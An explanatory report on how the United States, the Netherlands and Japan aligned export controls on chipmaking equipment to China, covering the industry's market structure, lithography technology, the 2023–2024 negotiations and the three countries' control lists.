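# How the United States, the Netherlands and Japan Align Their Export Controls on Chipmaking Equipment

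## Why can no single country control the sale of chipmaking machines?

Chipmaking equipment, which official texts call semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), is the machinery, parts and software that factories use to make computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Most of it comes from companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Since 2023, all three governments have restricted its sale abroad, above all to China, through export controls, which are laws that require companies to get government permission before certain goods leave the country. The United States aims to keep China from producing the chips that run artificial intelligence and advanced military computing. None of the three countries can do this alone, because each makes only some of the machines, and where their products overlap, a buyer refused in one country can try another.

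The chipmaking equipment industry is large and unusually concentrated. Worldwide sales were $136.2 billion in 2025, up 13% from 2024, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. The five largest suppliers were, in order, ASML of the Netherlands, Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and KLA of the United States. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants much tighter controls, estimates that these five hold 80–85% of the market. Equipment accounts for 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced chip factory, or fab, according to *Protecting the Foundation* by Chris McGuire (2025), who worked on these controls in the White House and the State Department and also argues for extending them.

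### How a wafer moves through a fab

A fab builds a chip in layers, and most layers go through a similar cycle. The cycle begins with deposition, in which a machine coats the wafer with a very thin film. The most exacting kind, atomic layer deposition, builds the film one layer of atoms at a time. Applied Materials and Lam Research are the leading makers of deposition machines.

Next, a machine called a coater/developer spreads a light-sensitive chemical, photoresist, over the film. Tokyo Electron had 91% of the small market for these machines in 2025, according to the investment research firm Envalith. The wafer then goes to lithography, where a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern from a plate, called a photomask, onto the photoresist. ASML dominates this step, with Nikon and Canon of Japan well behind.

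Etching cuts the printed pattern into the film underneath. Advanced chips rely mostly on dry etching, which uses ionised gas instead of liquid chemicals. Lam Research specialises in etching equipment and competes with Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. Other machines strip off the leftover photoresist and polish the surface flat before the next layer goes on, dozens of times per wafer.

Throughout production, the fab measures the wafer and checks it for defects, since an error in an early layer ruins everything above it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026) puts KLA's share of the market for this inspection and measurement equipment at 73.8% in 2025, up from 72.6% in 2024. The Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, puts KLA's share of the broader "process control" market at about 60%.

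The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has worked out market shares by the suppliers' home country. For 2024 they look like this:

| Step | Largest share | Second | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands, 79% | Japan, 17% | negligible (4% of the oldest type, i-line) |
| Deposition | United States, 61% | Japan, 15% | 7% |
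| Dry etching | United States, 59% | Japan, 29% | 11% |

These shares are based on revenue that companies report themselves, and a country can earn a respectable share by selling only simpler machines. China, for example, has 7% of the deposition market but less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition. ASML's share of lithography is a little higher in other estimates, at about 83%.

No American company is a significant seller of lithography machines, so a ban on American sales does nothing directly to keep them out of China. In dry etching, a ban on American machines leaves Japanese companies free to sell theirs. The Netherlands, for its part, could withhold ASML's machines but has only 11% of deposition. Even the national labels are a simplification. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's sole supplier of lenses and mirrors, and McGuire notes that the advanced machines of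 both ASML and Tokyo Electron need components that only American firms make. (Washington has turned that dependence into a legal claim over foreign machines.)

### Five kinds of lithography

Lithography limits how small a chip's features can get, which is why so much of the argument between the three governments concerns it. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, ranks the types in use from most to least advanced:

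1. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Only ASML sells these machines.
2. Immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV), which passes light of 193 nanometres through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. It dates from the mid-2000s, and ASML and Nikon make it.
3. Dry DUV with the same 193-nanometre light but no water, from the late 1990s.
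4. An older dry DUV type based on krypton fluoride lasers, from the late 1980s.
5. I-line, already widespread by the mid-1980s.

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin, which turn into a plasma that glows in the extreme ultraviolet. Glass and air absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, along with 131 immersion DUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Immersion machines still print most of the layers on every advanced chip. They brought in 42% of ASML's system sales in 2025, compared with 48% for EUV, according to the investor site Finviz. The three older types of machine together brought in 7%.

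The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and a layer of water allows a larger aperture. K reflects how well the fab has tuned the rest of the process, and export-control lists have traditionally set it at 0.35. With that value, an immersion machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35 has a smallest feature size of about 50 nanometres. For a standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, the result is about 14 nanometres. Skilled fabs achieve a lower K and can print features a little under 40 nanometres with a single immersion exposure.

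Despite this limit, fabs can use immersion machines to make the best chips through a technique called multiple patterning. To pack lines twice as tightly as one exposure allows, a fab puts every second line on one photomask and the rest on another. It prints and etches the first set, applies fresh photoresist, shifts the pattern sideways by half the spacing and prints the second set into the gaps. Each exposure stays within the machine's limit. In another version, the fab prints a line, deposits a thin film on both of its sides and then removes the line, leaving two narrow walls in its place. Repeating the process doubles the density again.

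A node is a generation of chip technology, and its name makes a chip's features sound smaller than they are. The tightest wiring on a "7-nanometre" chip is roughly 20 nanometres wide, which immersion lithography can produce with multiple patterning. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading maker of processors, was producing 7-nanometre chips for Huawei by 2023 without EUV.

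Multiple patterning slows production because every extra exposure requires more deposition, etching and inspection. It also increases waste, since a misalignment of a few nanometres between one exposure and the next can spoil the chip. The extra work makes a fab depend more on the steps in which American companies lead.

EUV is the only type of lithography machine that a single government can withhold from China, and the Dutch government has granted no licence to export it there since 2019. But withholding EUV is not enough to stop advanced chip production, because immersion DUV machines can substitute for it up to a point. Both the Netherlands and Japan make immersion machines, so a Dutch ban alone would send Chinese buyers to Nikon.

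### What counts as an advanced chip

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued rules meant to stop Chinese companies from making chips beyond certain thresholds:

- logic chips, which do the computing, at 16 nanometres or below;
- DRAM, a computer's short-term working memory, at 18 nanometres or below;
- NAND, the flash memory that stores data long term, at 128 layers or more.

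Chips past these thresholds are called "advanced-node" chips. The logic threshold, about 16 nanometres, is where the industry moved from flat transistors to FinFETs, in which the current runs through a raised fin that the switch surrounds on three sides. The House Select Committee on the CCP says the threshold was also chosen because China had little capacity at that level and because it is the level that matters for graphics processors and other AI chips. Most of the world's logic capacity is still above 16 nanometres, because older processors keep selling for decades. The memory thresholds, however, cover most of China's memory production, because memory makers continually upgrade their fabs.

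BIS now defines DRAM as advanced if it has a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias on a chip. The vias are vertical connections that let manufacturers stack DRAM into high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

The official case for the thresholds is about computing power. BIS argued in 2022 that China uses advanced chips in the supercomputers that help it design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. CSIS found this claim well supported, because *Wall Street Journal* reporters had reached the same conclusion from Chinese procurement documents and the United States openly uses its own supercomputers for such work. The second reason was AI, since training a leading model takes many advanced processors. A month before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, then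 the US national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in logic and memory chips.

Weapon systems also use plenty of older chips, which are cheaper and often tougher. The committee would therefore move the logic threshold for blacklisting Chinese manufacturers to 45 nanometres. This would depart from the 2022 policy, which left China free to make older chips.

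### Licences

Export controls usually require a licence for a given sale rather than banning it outright. The government may judge each application on its merits, or it may apply a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. For a Chinese buyer, a presumption of denial is in practice a ban. CSIS observed that the Dutch government might switch from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing the change, which makes it hard for an ally to tell how strict a partner is.

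Controls also differ in what triggers the licence requirement. A countrywide control requires a licence to send an item to any buyer in a country. The October 2022 rules did this for 11 types of equipment used only to make advanced chips. End-use and end-user controls depend on what the item is for and who receives it, and they matter because much equipment works equally well for old and new chips. In 2022, for example, SMIC's fabs that made 14-nanometre chips faced a presumption of denial on every American machine, even an ordinary one. Its 28-nanometre fabs could still buy ordinary machines, though not the 11 advanced types. The main American end-user control is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

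An end-use control restricts less trade than a countrywide one, but it is easier to evade. A 14-nanometre fab can also use a machine that may lawfully be sold to a 28-nanometre fab, so enforcing the control requires knowing where each machine ends up.

### When a rival steps in

Backfilling occurs when a supplier in another country makes the sales that a restricted supplier no longer can. In the simplest case, the rival already has a comparable machine and takes the order. American officials worried more about a slower case, in which the restrictions lead a rival to develop a new machine. For example, an American company might lead the world in one type of deposition machine. A Japanese company could develop a competing model but doesn't try, because the research would cost billions of dollars and the American company would keep most of the customers. If Washington then forbids the American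 company to sell to China, the Japanese company has a big market with no strong competitor and can recover the cost of the research. A few years later it has a good machine, which it also offers to fabs in Taiwan and the United States. The American company then faces a new competitor in addition to losing its Chinese revenue, and China still gets the equipment.

The Chinese market is big enough to make this a serious prospect. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five leading suppliers in 2024, 39% of those companies' total revenue. CSIS judged that China alone would probably need decades to replace the American machines it could no longer buy, but with Dutch or Japanese help might be "back up and running in as little as a year or two". The estimate is rough, but the gap is so wide that even a large error would not change the conclusion. Washington felt able to act first and look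 for partners afterwards because no foreign substitute yet existed for the 11 advanced types, which gave it some time.

By late 2025, McGuire was telling Congress that allied companies had backfilled American sales at several advanced Chinese fabs. Chinese suppliers have gained too. TechInsights attributes part of their recent growth to foreign companies pulling back, and Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) puts the domestic share of China's equipment market at 21% in the second quarter of 2025. An agreement among the three governments can restrict sales by allied companies, but it can restrain Chinese equipment makers only through the foreign parts they still buy.

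### Why the existing forum did not serve

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan already belonged to an international forum for agreeing on export controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement. It was set up after the Cold War and has 42 member countries. They keep a common list of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member agrees to require export licences for everything on the list, but decides for itself whether to grant them.

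When the three governments negotiated, the list covered lithography machines only if they used a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or had a smallest feature of 45 nanometres or less by the formula above. This included EUV machines but not immersion DUV machines, which use light of exactly 193 nanometres and have a smallest feature of about 50 nanometres by the same formula. The formula does not account for multiple patterning. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out that, with repeated exposures, immersion machines, dry machines and even some krypton fluoride machines can produce features smaller than 45 nanometres. CSIS accepted that this was possible in theory but doubted that anyone could make advanced chips on old equipment alone in competitive quantities and at a competitive price.

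The members could in principle have rewritten the entry, but changes to the list need consensus, and Russia is a member. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it became a major target of technology controls and made clear that it would veto any reform of the list.

The deadlock hampered the Netherlands and Japan more than the United States. A 2018 law gives the US Commerce Department broad grounds to control goods that are not on the Wassenaar list. European Union and Japanese controls follow the list much more closely, as CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* explains, although both systems allow some national measures. The United States could therefore write its October 2022 rules without other countries' agreement, while the Netherlands and Japan first had to find grounds in their own laws for going beyond the list.

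## How did the Netherlands and Japan come to restrict their own companies?

The Dutch government had blocked sales of EUV machines to China three years before the October 2022 rules. It could do so without a new law because EUV was on the Wassenaar list. Extending the restrictions beyond EUV took two rounds of bargaining, one that ended in January 2023 and another that ran through 2024. Much of what happened in both is public only through unnamed sources.

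### The licence that lapsed in 2019

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which Nikkei and others identified as SMIC. Most of what is publicly known about the American response comes from Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, a January 2020 article that relies largely on unnamed officials.

According to those officials, Washington first looked for a way to block the sale directly. American rules at the time could apply to a foreign-made product bound for China if American components made up more than 25% of its value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and, one source said, found that its American content fell short of that share.

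The United States could then only try to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale. Defence Department officials met their Dutch counterparts several times, and there were meetings at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale while visiting the Netherlands in June 2019. When Rutte came to the White House on 18 July, the deputity national security adviser, Charles Kupperman, raised the sale with the Dutch delegation. American officials also gave Rutte an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology.

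A public database kept by the Dutch foreign ministry shows that ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and that the ministry granted no new one in the following eight weeks, when it would normally have considered a renewal. The documentary record does not show why. The licence had already expired when Rutte reached Washington, so his visit may have influenced the decision not to replace it, but not the expiry itself. The Dutch government said only that it had sovereign discretion over such licences. The $150 million machine had still not shipped when Reuters published its report.

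The halt was a Dutch decision, which the Americans had lobbied for because their own rules did not cover the machine. Some later accounts get this wrong. Fortune's *US widens chip controls leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024), for instance, attributes the halt to American rules imposed in 2019.

### The 2021 recommendation

The halt did not affect the rest of ASML's business in China, and the company expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020. In early 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body created by Congress, proposed going further. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* called on the State and Commerce Departments to align the export controls of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. All three countries would apply a presumption of denial to sales to China of high-end chipmaking equipment, particularly EUV and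 immersion DUV machines. The policy would also cover specialised parts for EUV machines, such as light sources and mirrors.

The commission expected that China would find it hard to build a leading-edge chip industry of its own, and that its existing fabs would deteriorate somewhat because repairs would become more difficult. The larger goal was to keep the United States two generations ahead in chip design and production.

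The commission also saw that many allies lacked the legal power to restrict exports that were not on internationally agreed lists. It wanted American diplomats to press them to pass laws allowing national controls, because controls on a product that several countries sell are "only as strong as their weakest link".

Van Gerven pointed out in the Dutch trade press article *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* that EUV was then the only restricted type of lithography machine. It remained the only one for two more years.

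### Why Washington moved first

The commission had proposed that the United States first seek the allies' agreement on lithography and then consider controls on further types of equipment. The Biden administration consulted the allies but issued its rules on 7 October 2022 without waiting for them to agree.

CSIS gives two reasons. Chinese chipmakers expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, so each month of negotiation gave them time to get more machines. The administration also wanted to show the Dutch and the Japanese that it wouldn't ask them to bear a cost American companies weren't already bearing.

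This was a gamble, since Dutch and Japanese companies were free to backfill until their governments agreed to stop them.

CSIS thinks the administration also made agreement easier in two ways. First, its October rules emphasized nuclear weapons and missiles. Article 4 of the European Union's regulation on dual-use goods lets a member state control goods that are not on the EU list if they may contribute to such weapons. A Dutch cabinet relying on Article 4 could act without a vote in Brussels or in the Dutch parliament, where its majority was thin. Second, in December 2022 the administration put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading maker of lithography machines, on the Entity List. The company needed foreign parts, and if it struggled to get them, ASML and Nikon had less reason to fear losing their Chinese customers to it. In both cases CSIS is inferring American motives,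 though its inferences fit what the administration did.

### The talks in Washington

On 12 December 2022, the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* published the first report of an accord to limit exports of chip technology to China. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked why nobody had told them. The foreign trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, answered that talks with partner countries were confidential and that policy changes were "not at issue at present" (Tweede Kamer, 2022). She also referred them to a confidential technical briefing on 8 December. She neither confirmed nor denied the report, and three months later she announced a change of policy.

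In January 2023 President Biden met separately with Rutte and the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, to push for tighter controls. Dutch and Japanese officials then came to Washington for talks led by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, which ended on 27 January.

The White House confirmed that the talks had taken place, but John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, declined to say whether there was a deal on chip equipment. He said the talks had covered "safety and security of emerging technologies" and aid to Ukraine, among other things. News of the deal came from one unnamed person who spoke to the Associated Press that Sunday (Durbin and Madhani, 2023, *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*). Rutte said the subject was so sensitive that his government chose to communicate about it "in a very limited way". ASML said it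 had no details.

In the talks, the United States wanted the Dutch and Japanese governments to promise that their companies would not sell China the kinds of machines that American companies no longer could. It also wanted an end to sales of advanced lithography machines to China. CSIS inferred these aims from the structure of the industry and the text of the October rules, and people with knowledge of the deal then confirmed that it covered both. They did not say which lithography machines would be restricted. CSIS predicted that the restrictions would start at immersion DUV, and the rules that the two governments later published confirmed this.

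No government published the terms of the agreement. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023) repeats a press source's explanation that the Netherlands and Japan feared Chinese retaliation, since both have companies that do business in China. For similar reasons, the Dutch and Japanese governments each chose to draft their own measures instead of adopting the American ones.

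Some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding" because they had not yet settled some of the details. The word also suited governments that did not want to be seen signing something against China. But the lack of a text has become a problem for all three. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that members of Congress see their bill as the logical response to allies who have not kept their commitments. Nobody outside the three governments can check that charge against the commitments. The Dutch and Japanese officials may well have left Washington in 2023 believing they had promised less than the Americans thought.

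### The announcements of 2023

On 8 March 2023 Schreinemacher told parliament by letter that the Netherlands was preparing national controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. Semiconductors, she wrote, were "of great strategic importance for future military and civilian applications", in the translation given by WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023). She gave three goals for the policy:

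- to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction;
- to avoid unwanted strategic dependence on other countries in the long run;
- to preserve Dutch technological leadership.

She did not mention China, the United States or Japan.

The legal basis was broader than CSIS had expected. CSIS later noted that Schreinemacher invoked Article 9 of the EU regulation, which allows national controls for reasons of public security or human rights. The article requires a government to notify the European Commission, as the Dutch government did, but it permits aims unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as technological leadership.

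ASML responded the same day. Its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) said that the company would need licences for its most advanced immersion machines but did not expect a material effect on its finances. The government published the order on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. In the government's announcement, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), Schreinemacher said that the government was acting on "national security grounds" and that companies would have time to adapt. ASML had licences to keep shipping some of the newly restricted machines until the end of the year.

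Japan announced its own plan at the end of March. From July 2023, exporters would need a licence for 23 types of equipment, including lithography, deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection machines. The list affected Nikon, Tokyo Electron and Screen Holdings, among others. The government did not need a vote in parliament because it made the change by amending an ordinance under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Companies could comment on a draft first.

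Japan's licence requirement applied to every destination, and the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that Japan did "not have one particular country in mind". This made the Japanese rules broader on paper than the American ones, but a government that licenses exports everywhere can approve sales to Taiwan and refuse them to China, so the geographic scope is a poor guide to how strict it is. Schreinemacher took the same approach, calling the Dutch measures "country-neutral" in a further letter to parliament dated 21 April, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023).

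China's ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, told a Dutch newspaper in March that the controls would "not be without consequences" and that China "won't just swallow this". Japan's foreign minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, went to Beijing days after the Japanese announcement and heard China's objections from his counterpart, Qin Gang. At the World Trade Organization, Chinese officials called on the three countries to give formal notice of their arrangement. The silence about the January talks did not keep China from noticing that the rules were aimed at it, although it may have made the reaction milder.

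### The second round

The Dutch order of 2023 covered ASML's newer immersion machines but left out two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, which Chinese fabs could still buy under Dutch rules. Later that year the United States, acting on its own, required an American licence for some sales of these two models because they contain American components.

Dutch politicians were angry that ASML now needed US permission for sales that their own government allowed. Members of the CDA, D66 and Volt parties questioned Schreinemacher in parliament and wanted the cabinet to stand up for the company, according to the Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China*. One objected to the Americans "unilaterally changing the rules in the middle of the game". Schreinemacher promised to raise the matter in Brussels, according to Techzine's *Dutch government to question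 ASML export restrictions in Brussels*.

Meanwhile, the Dutch government was getting stricter with the machines it did control. On 1 January 2024, ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked a licence for two of its newer immersion models, the 2050i and 2100i, which affected a small number of customers in China. Press reports citing unnamed sources attributed the revocation to a request from American officials to stop some of the last shipments.

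By April 2024 the United States was reportedly also asking the Netherlands to make its companies stop servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls took effect. This ban would have reached much further than a halt to new sales, because Chinese fabs already had many of these machines and depended on ASML to keep them running.

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported, again from unnamed sources, that American officials had told allies they were considering using the foreign direct product rule if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. Under the rule, the United States claims authority over foreign-made goods produced with American technology, so it could have restricted the two companies without the consent of either government. No official document records the threat, but it is plausible because the Americans had just used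 a related rule against the 1970i and 1980i, and the MATCH Act would write a similar threat into law.

On 7 September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of the two older models and began requiring a Dutch licence to export them outside the European Union. In the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the new trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had acted "for reasons of security", because technological advances had made exports of this equipment riskier.

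The change affected who issued the licences more than what China could buy. Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan and China, described the new Dutch controls as nearly identical to the American ones of the year before. ASML had previously applied to Washington for these licences, as GPS Daily's *Dutch match US export curbs on semiconductor machines* explains, and could now apply to The Hague. According to TRT World, the company called the move a "technical change" that would harmonise licensing, and told investors to expect no effect on its results. Adopting the American rule as its own gave the Dutch government a way to recover authority over its largest company.

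The Biden administration finished the round on 2 December 2024 with two new rules. They put 140 more companies on the Entity List, expanded the foreign direct product rule and restricted high-bandwidth memory, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. The expanded rule exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands and Japan, so the administration did not carry out the threat reported in July.

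Six weeks later Klever announced another expansion of the Dutch controls, which added certain measuring and inspection equipment from 1 April 2025. The Dutch government's *Klever export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened* (2025) described the expansion as covering "only a very limited number of technologies and goods". Techzine's *Netherlands further tightens export restrictions on chip equipment* named ASML and ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, among the few companies affected.

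### A slowdown after 2024

Under Biden, BIS updated its chip controls about once a year. As ChinaTalk points out, BIS has made no substantive update to the equipment controls since December 2024. The Trump administration has been reluctant to add to them and has at times considered loosening controls on chips.

Two measures that would have tightened American controls have stalled. In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates. Without such a rule, a listed company may be able to buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and the *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. *DeepSeek、長鑫存儲逃過一劫？* (2026), from the Taiwanese technology site TechNews, relays a Reuters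 report that the government has also held back Entity List entries it prepared in 2025 for more than 100 Chinese companies, including ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a major maker of memory chips.

The pause does not cover all export controls. In November 2026 BIS issued a substantial rule on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in foreign data centres. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists four main changes, all of which concern chips, data centres or the checks that chip manufacturers must make on their customers, and none of which concerns chipmaking machines. In its announcement (2026), BIS credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which suggests that decisions about China controls have partly shifted away from BIS, which administers them.

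The allies have not changed their controls much either. Japan has added to its list in small steps. In April 2024, for example, it proposed requiring licences to export four more technologies, including quantum computers and a type of electron microscope for examining chips. Both governments still let their companies service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, which American companies may not do.

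In the Netherlands, the argument has shifted to the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's sales. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the current trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November 2026 that the country "will not be dictated to". A week later, the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress to oppose the bill (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

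### Why did they agree?

There is good evidence that American pressure mattered. Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, told Bloomberg in January 2025 that "the Biden administration pushed very hard" (*Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says*, 2025). The timing also suggests this. The Dutch government approved an EUV sale in 2018, then let the licence lapse after months of American lobbying. It did nothing about immersion machines when NSCAI recommended controls in 2021, but announced controls five months after the United States had acted. It took over licensing of the two older models less than a year after the United States began requiring licences for them.

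But American pressure alone does not explain the Dutch decisions. In 2019 the Dutch government stopped the EUV sale even though Washington had no legal means to stop it, and Reuters' sources describe arguments and intelligence briefings, not threats. In 2024 the Dutch government reportedly faced a severe American threat, but it still did not stop ASML from servicing its machines in China.

The ministers' statements that they acted for security are weaker evidence of their motives than they seem. The Netherlands can restrict goods outside the EU list only on certain grounds, and public security is the most convenient of these, so Schreinemacher and Klever would have had to cite it whatever their reasons. The same applies to Japan, which justified its controls under a clause in its trade law about maintaining international peace and security.

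Other remarks are better evidence of Dutch concern about China because no law required them. In the interview in which he described the American pressure, Schoof also said that the two countries "are aligned" on China. Rutte wrote in February 2023 that he could not see how this would be China's century. By then, a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, American help had raised Dutch confidence in the United States and made the government warier of China. The concern therefore appears to have been real, though weaker than in Washington. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, still thinks the Dutch underrate the danger. CNAS (2026) argues that China works with Russia on battlefield AI, so machines sold by ASML could indirectly strengthen Russia, the most immediate threat to the Netherlands.

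The first controls were expected to do little financial harm, which gave the Netherlands and Japan less commercial reason to refuse them, even though ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose customers. ASML expected no material effect in 2023 and no effect from the change in 2024, and Nishimura predicted little harm to Japanese companies' earnings. This was partly by design. In written answers to parliament in 2023, recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch government called its choice of controls "surgical" and said it would consider whether companies abroad faced the same limits before adding more. Because the United States had gone first, ASML and Tokyo Electron did not have to worry that American companies would pick up the sales they lost.

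The most likely explanation is that the Dutch government shared enough of the American concern to be open to persuasion, and that American pressure largely determined when it acted. Agreeing was easier because the controls cost ASML little, which also helps explain why the Dutch have resisted the later demands, which would cost the company much more.

Much less is publicly known about how Japan's government reached its decision. Commercial interest is very unlikely to have been the main reason. Japanese companies already competed with American ones in deposition and etching, so they were the best placed to take the sales American companies had to give up, yet the government put both kinds of machine on its list of 23 restricted types of equipment. At about the same time, it announced more money for Rapidus, a state-backed company trying to make advanced chips in Japan, but that does little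 for equipment makers such as Tokyo Electron.

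## Which machines does each country's rule cover?

A control list describes machines by what they can do, not by brand or model. An entry might cover any deposition machine of a certain type whose chamber works at 685 °C or below. Exporters have to check their own products against the description. They need a licence to export a product that matches, but may freely sell one that falls just short unless another rule applies. The American, Dutch and Japanese lists describe many of the same machines, and parts of the Dutch list are almost a translation of the American one. The countries differ more in how far their lists extend below the most advanced machines and in how their officials treat applications to sell to China.

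### The law behind each list

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the American list. The Act makes it US policy to restrict goods that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country at the expense of American security. It also allows controls for foreign policy reasons, such as human rights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually adds chipmaking equipment through interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December, three days before its publication. Exporters had until 31 December to comply with the new equipment entries, and the public could comment until the end of January.

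BIS built up the equipment list in three main steps:

- In October 2022 it created an entry with the code 3B090 for the 11 advanced types of machine.
- In October 2023 it moved these into two existing entries, 3B001 for production equipment and 3B002 for inspection equipment, and added more machines. It also applied the licence requirement to Macau and to "Country Group D:5", a set of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China and Russia.
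- In December 2024 it revised both entries and created two new ones, 3B993 and 3B994. Many of the machines in 3B993 fall just below a threshold in 3B001.

The Dutch list is the annex to a ministerial regulation, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, published in 2023 in the Staatscourant, the Dutch official gazette. The regulation forbids anyone to export the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister. The minister's power comes from a Dutch decree on strategic goods, which relies on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation.

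The explanatory note has to make a security case to satisfy Article 9. It argues that the machines produce chips that could be crucial to advanced weapons, and that uncontrolled exports could have other significant but unspecified long-term consequences for the security of the Netherlands and its allies. CSIS notes that Schreinemacher's letter of March 2023 also cited Article 10, which lets other EU countries require a licence for goods on the Dutch list in some circumstances.

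Part of the Dutch list has since become European law. In September 2025 the European Commission added a group of chipmaking machines to Annex I, the EU's common list of dual-use goods. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) then removed them from the Dutch list with effect from 15 November. The group includes the newer immersion machines, so exporting one from Germany or Belgium now requires a licence, as it does from the Netherlands. The older immersion machines stayed on the national list, along with most of the deposition entries and all the cleaning and inspection entries. A Dutch minister can change the national list by regulation, but changing Annex I requires an act of the Commission.

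Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Two cabinet orders under the Act list broad categories of controlled goods and technology, and a ministerial ordinance gives the technical details. METI, the trade ministry, amended only the ordinance. It published a draft on 31 March 2023 and took comments until 29 April, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. METI issued the final text on 23 May, and it took effect on 23 July. The amendment also covers computer programs designed for the newly listed machines, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Government Imposes Additional Controls on Semiconductor Related Items*.

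### The lists side by side

The table gives the date each government began controlling each type of machine. The number of entries is only a rough guide to coverage, because one entry can describe a single process and another a whole class of equipment.

| Type of machine | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Listed before 2022; related photomask and photoresist equipment since October 2023 | Listed under EU rules before 2019; protective films for EUV photomasks since September 2023 | Listed before 2023, following the Wassenaar list |
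| Immersion DUV lithography | Newer models since October 2023; some sales of older models since late 2023, with an entry of their own since December 2024 | Newer models since September 2023 (EU-wide since November 2025); older models since September 2024 | July 2023 (4 lithography entries in all) |
| Deposition | October 2022, expanded since | September 2023 (3 entries); 7 more since April 2025 | July 2023 (11 entries) |
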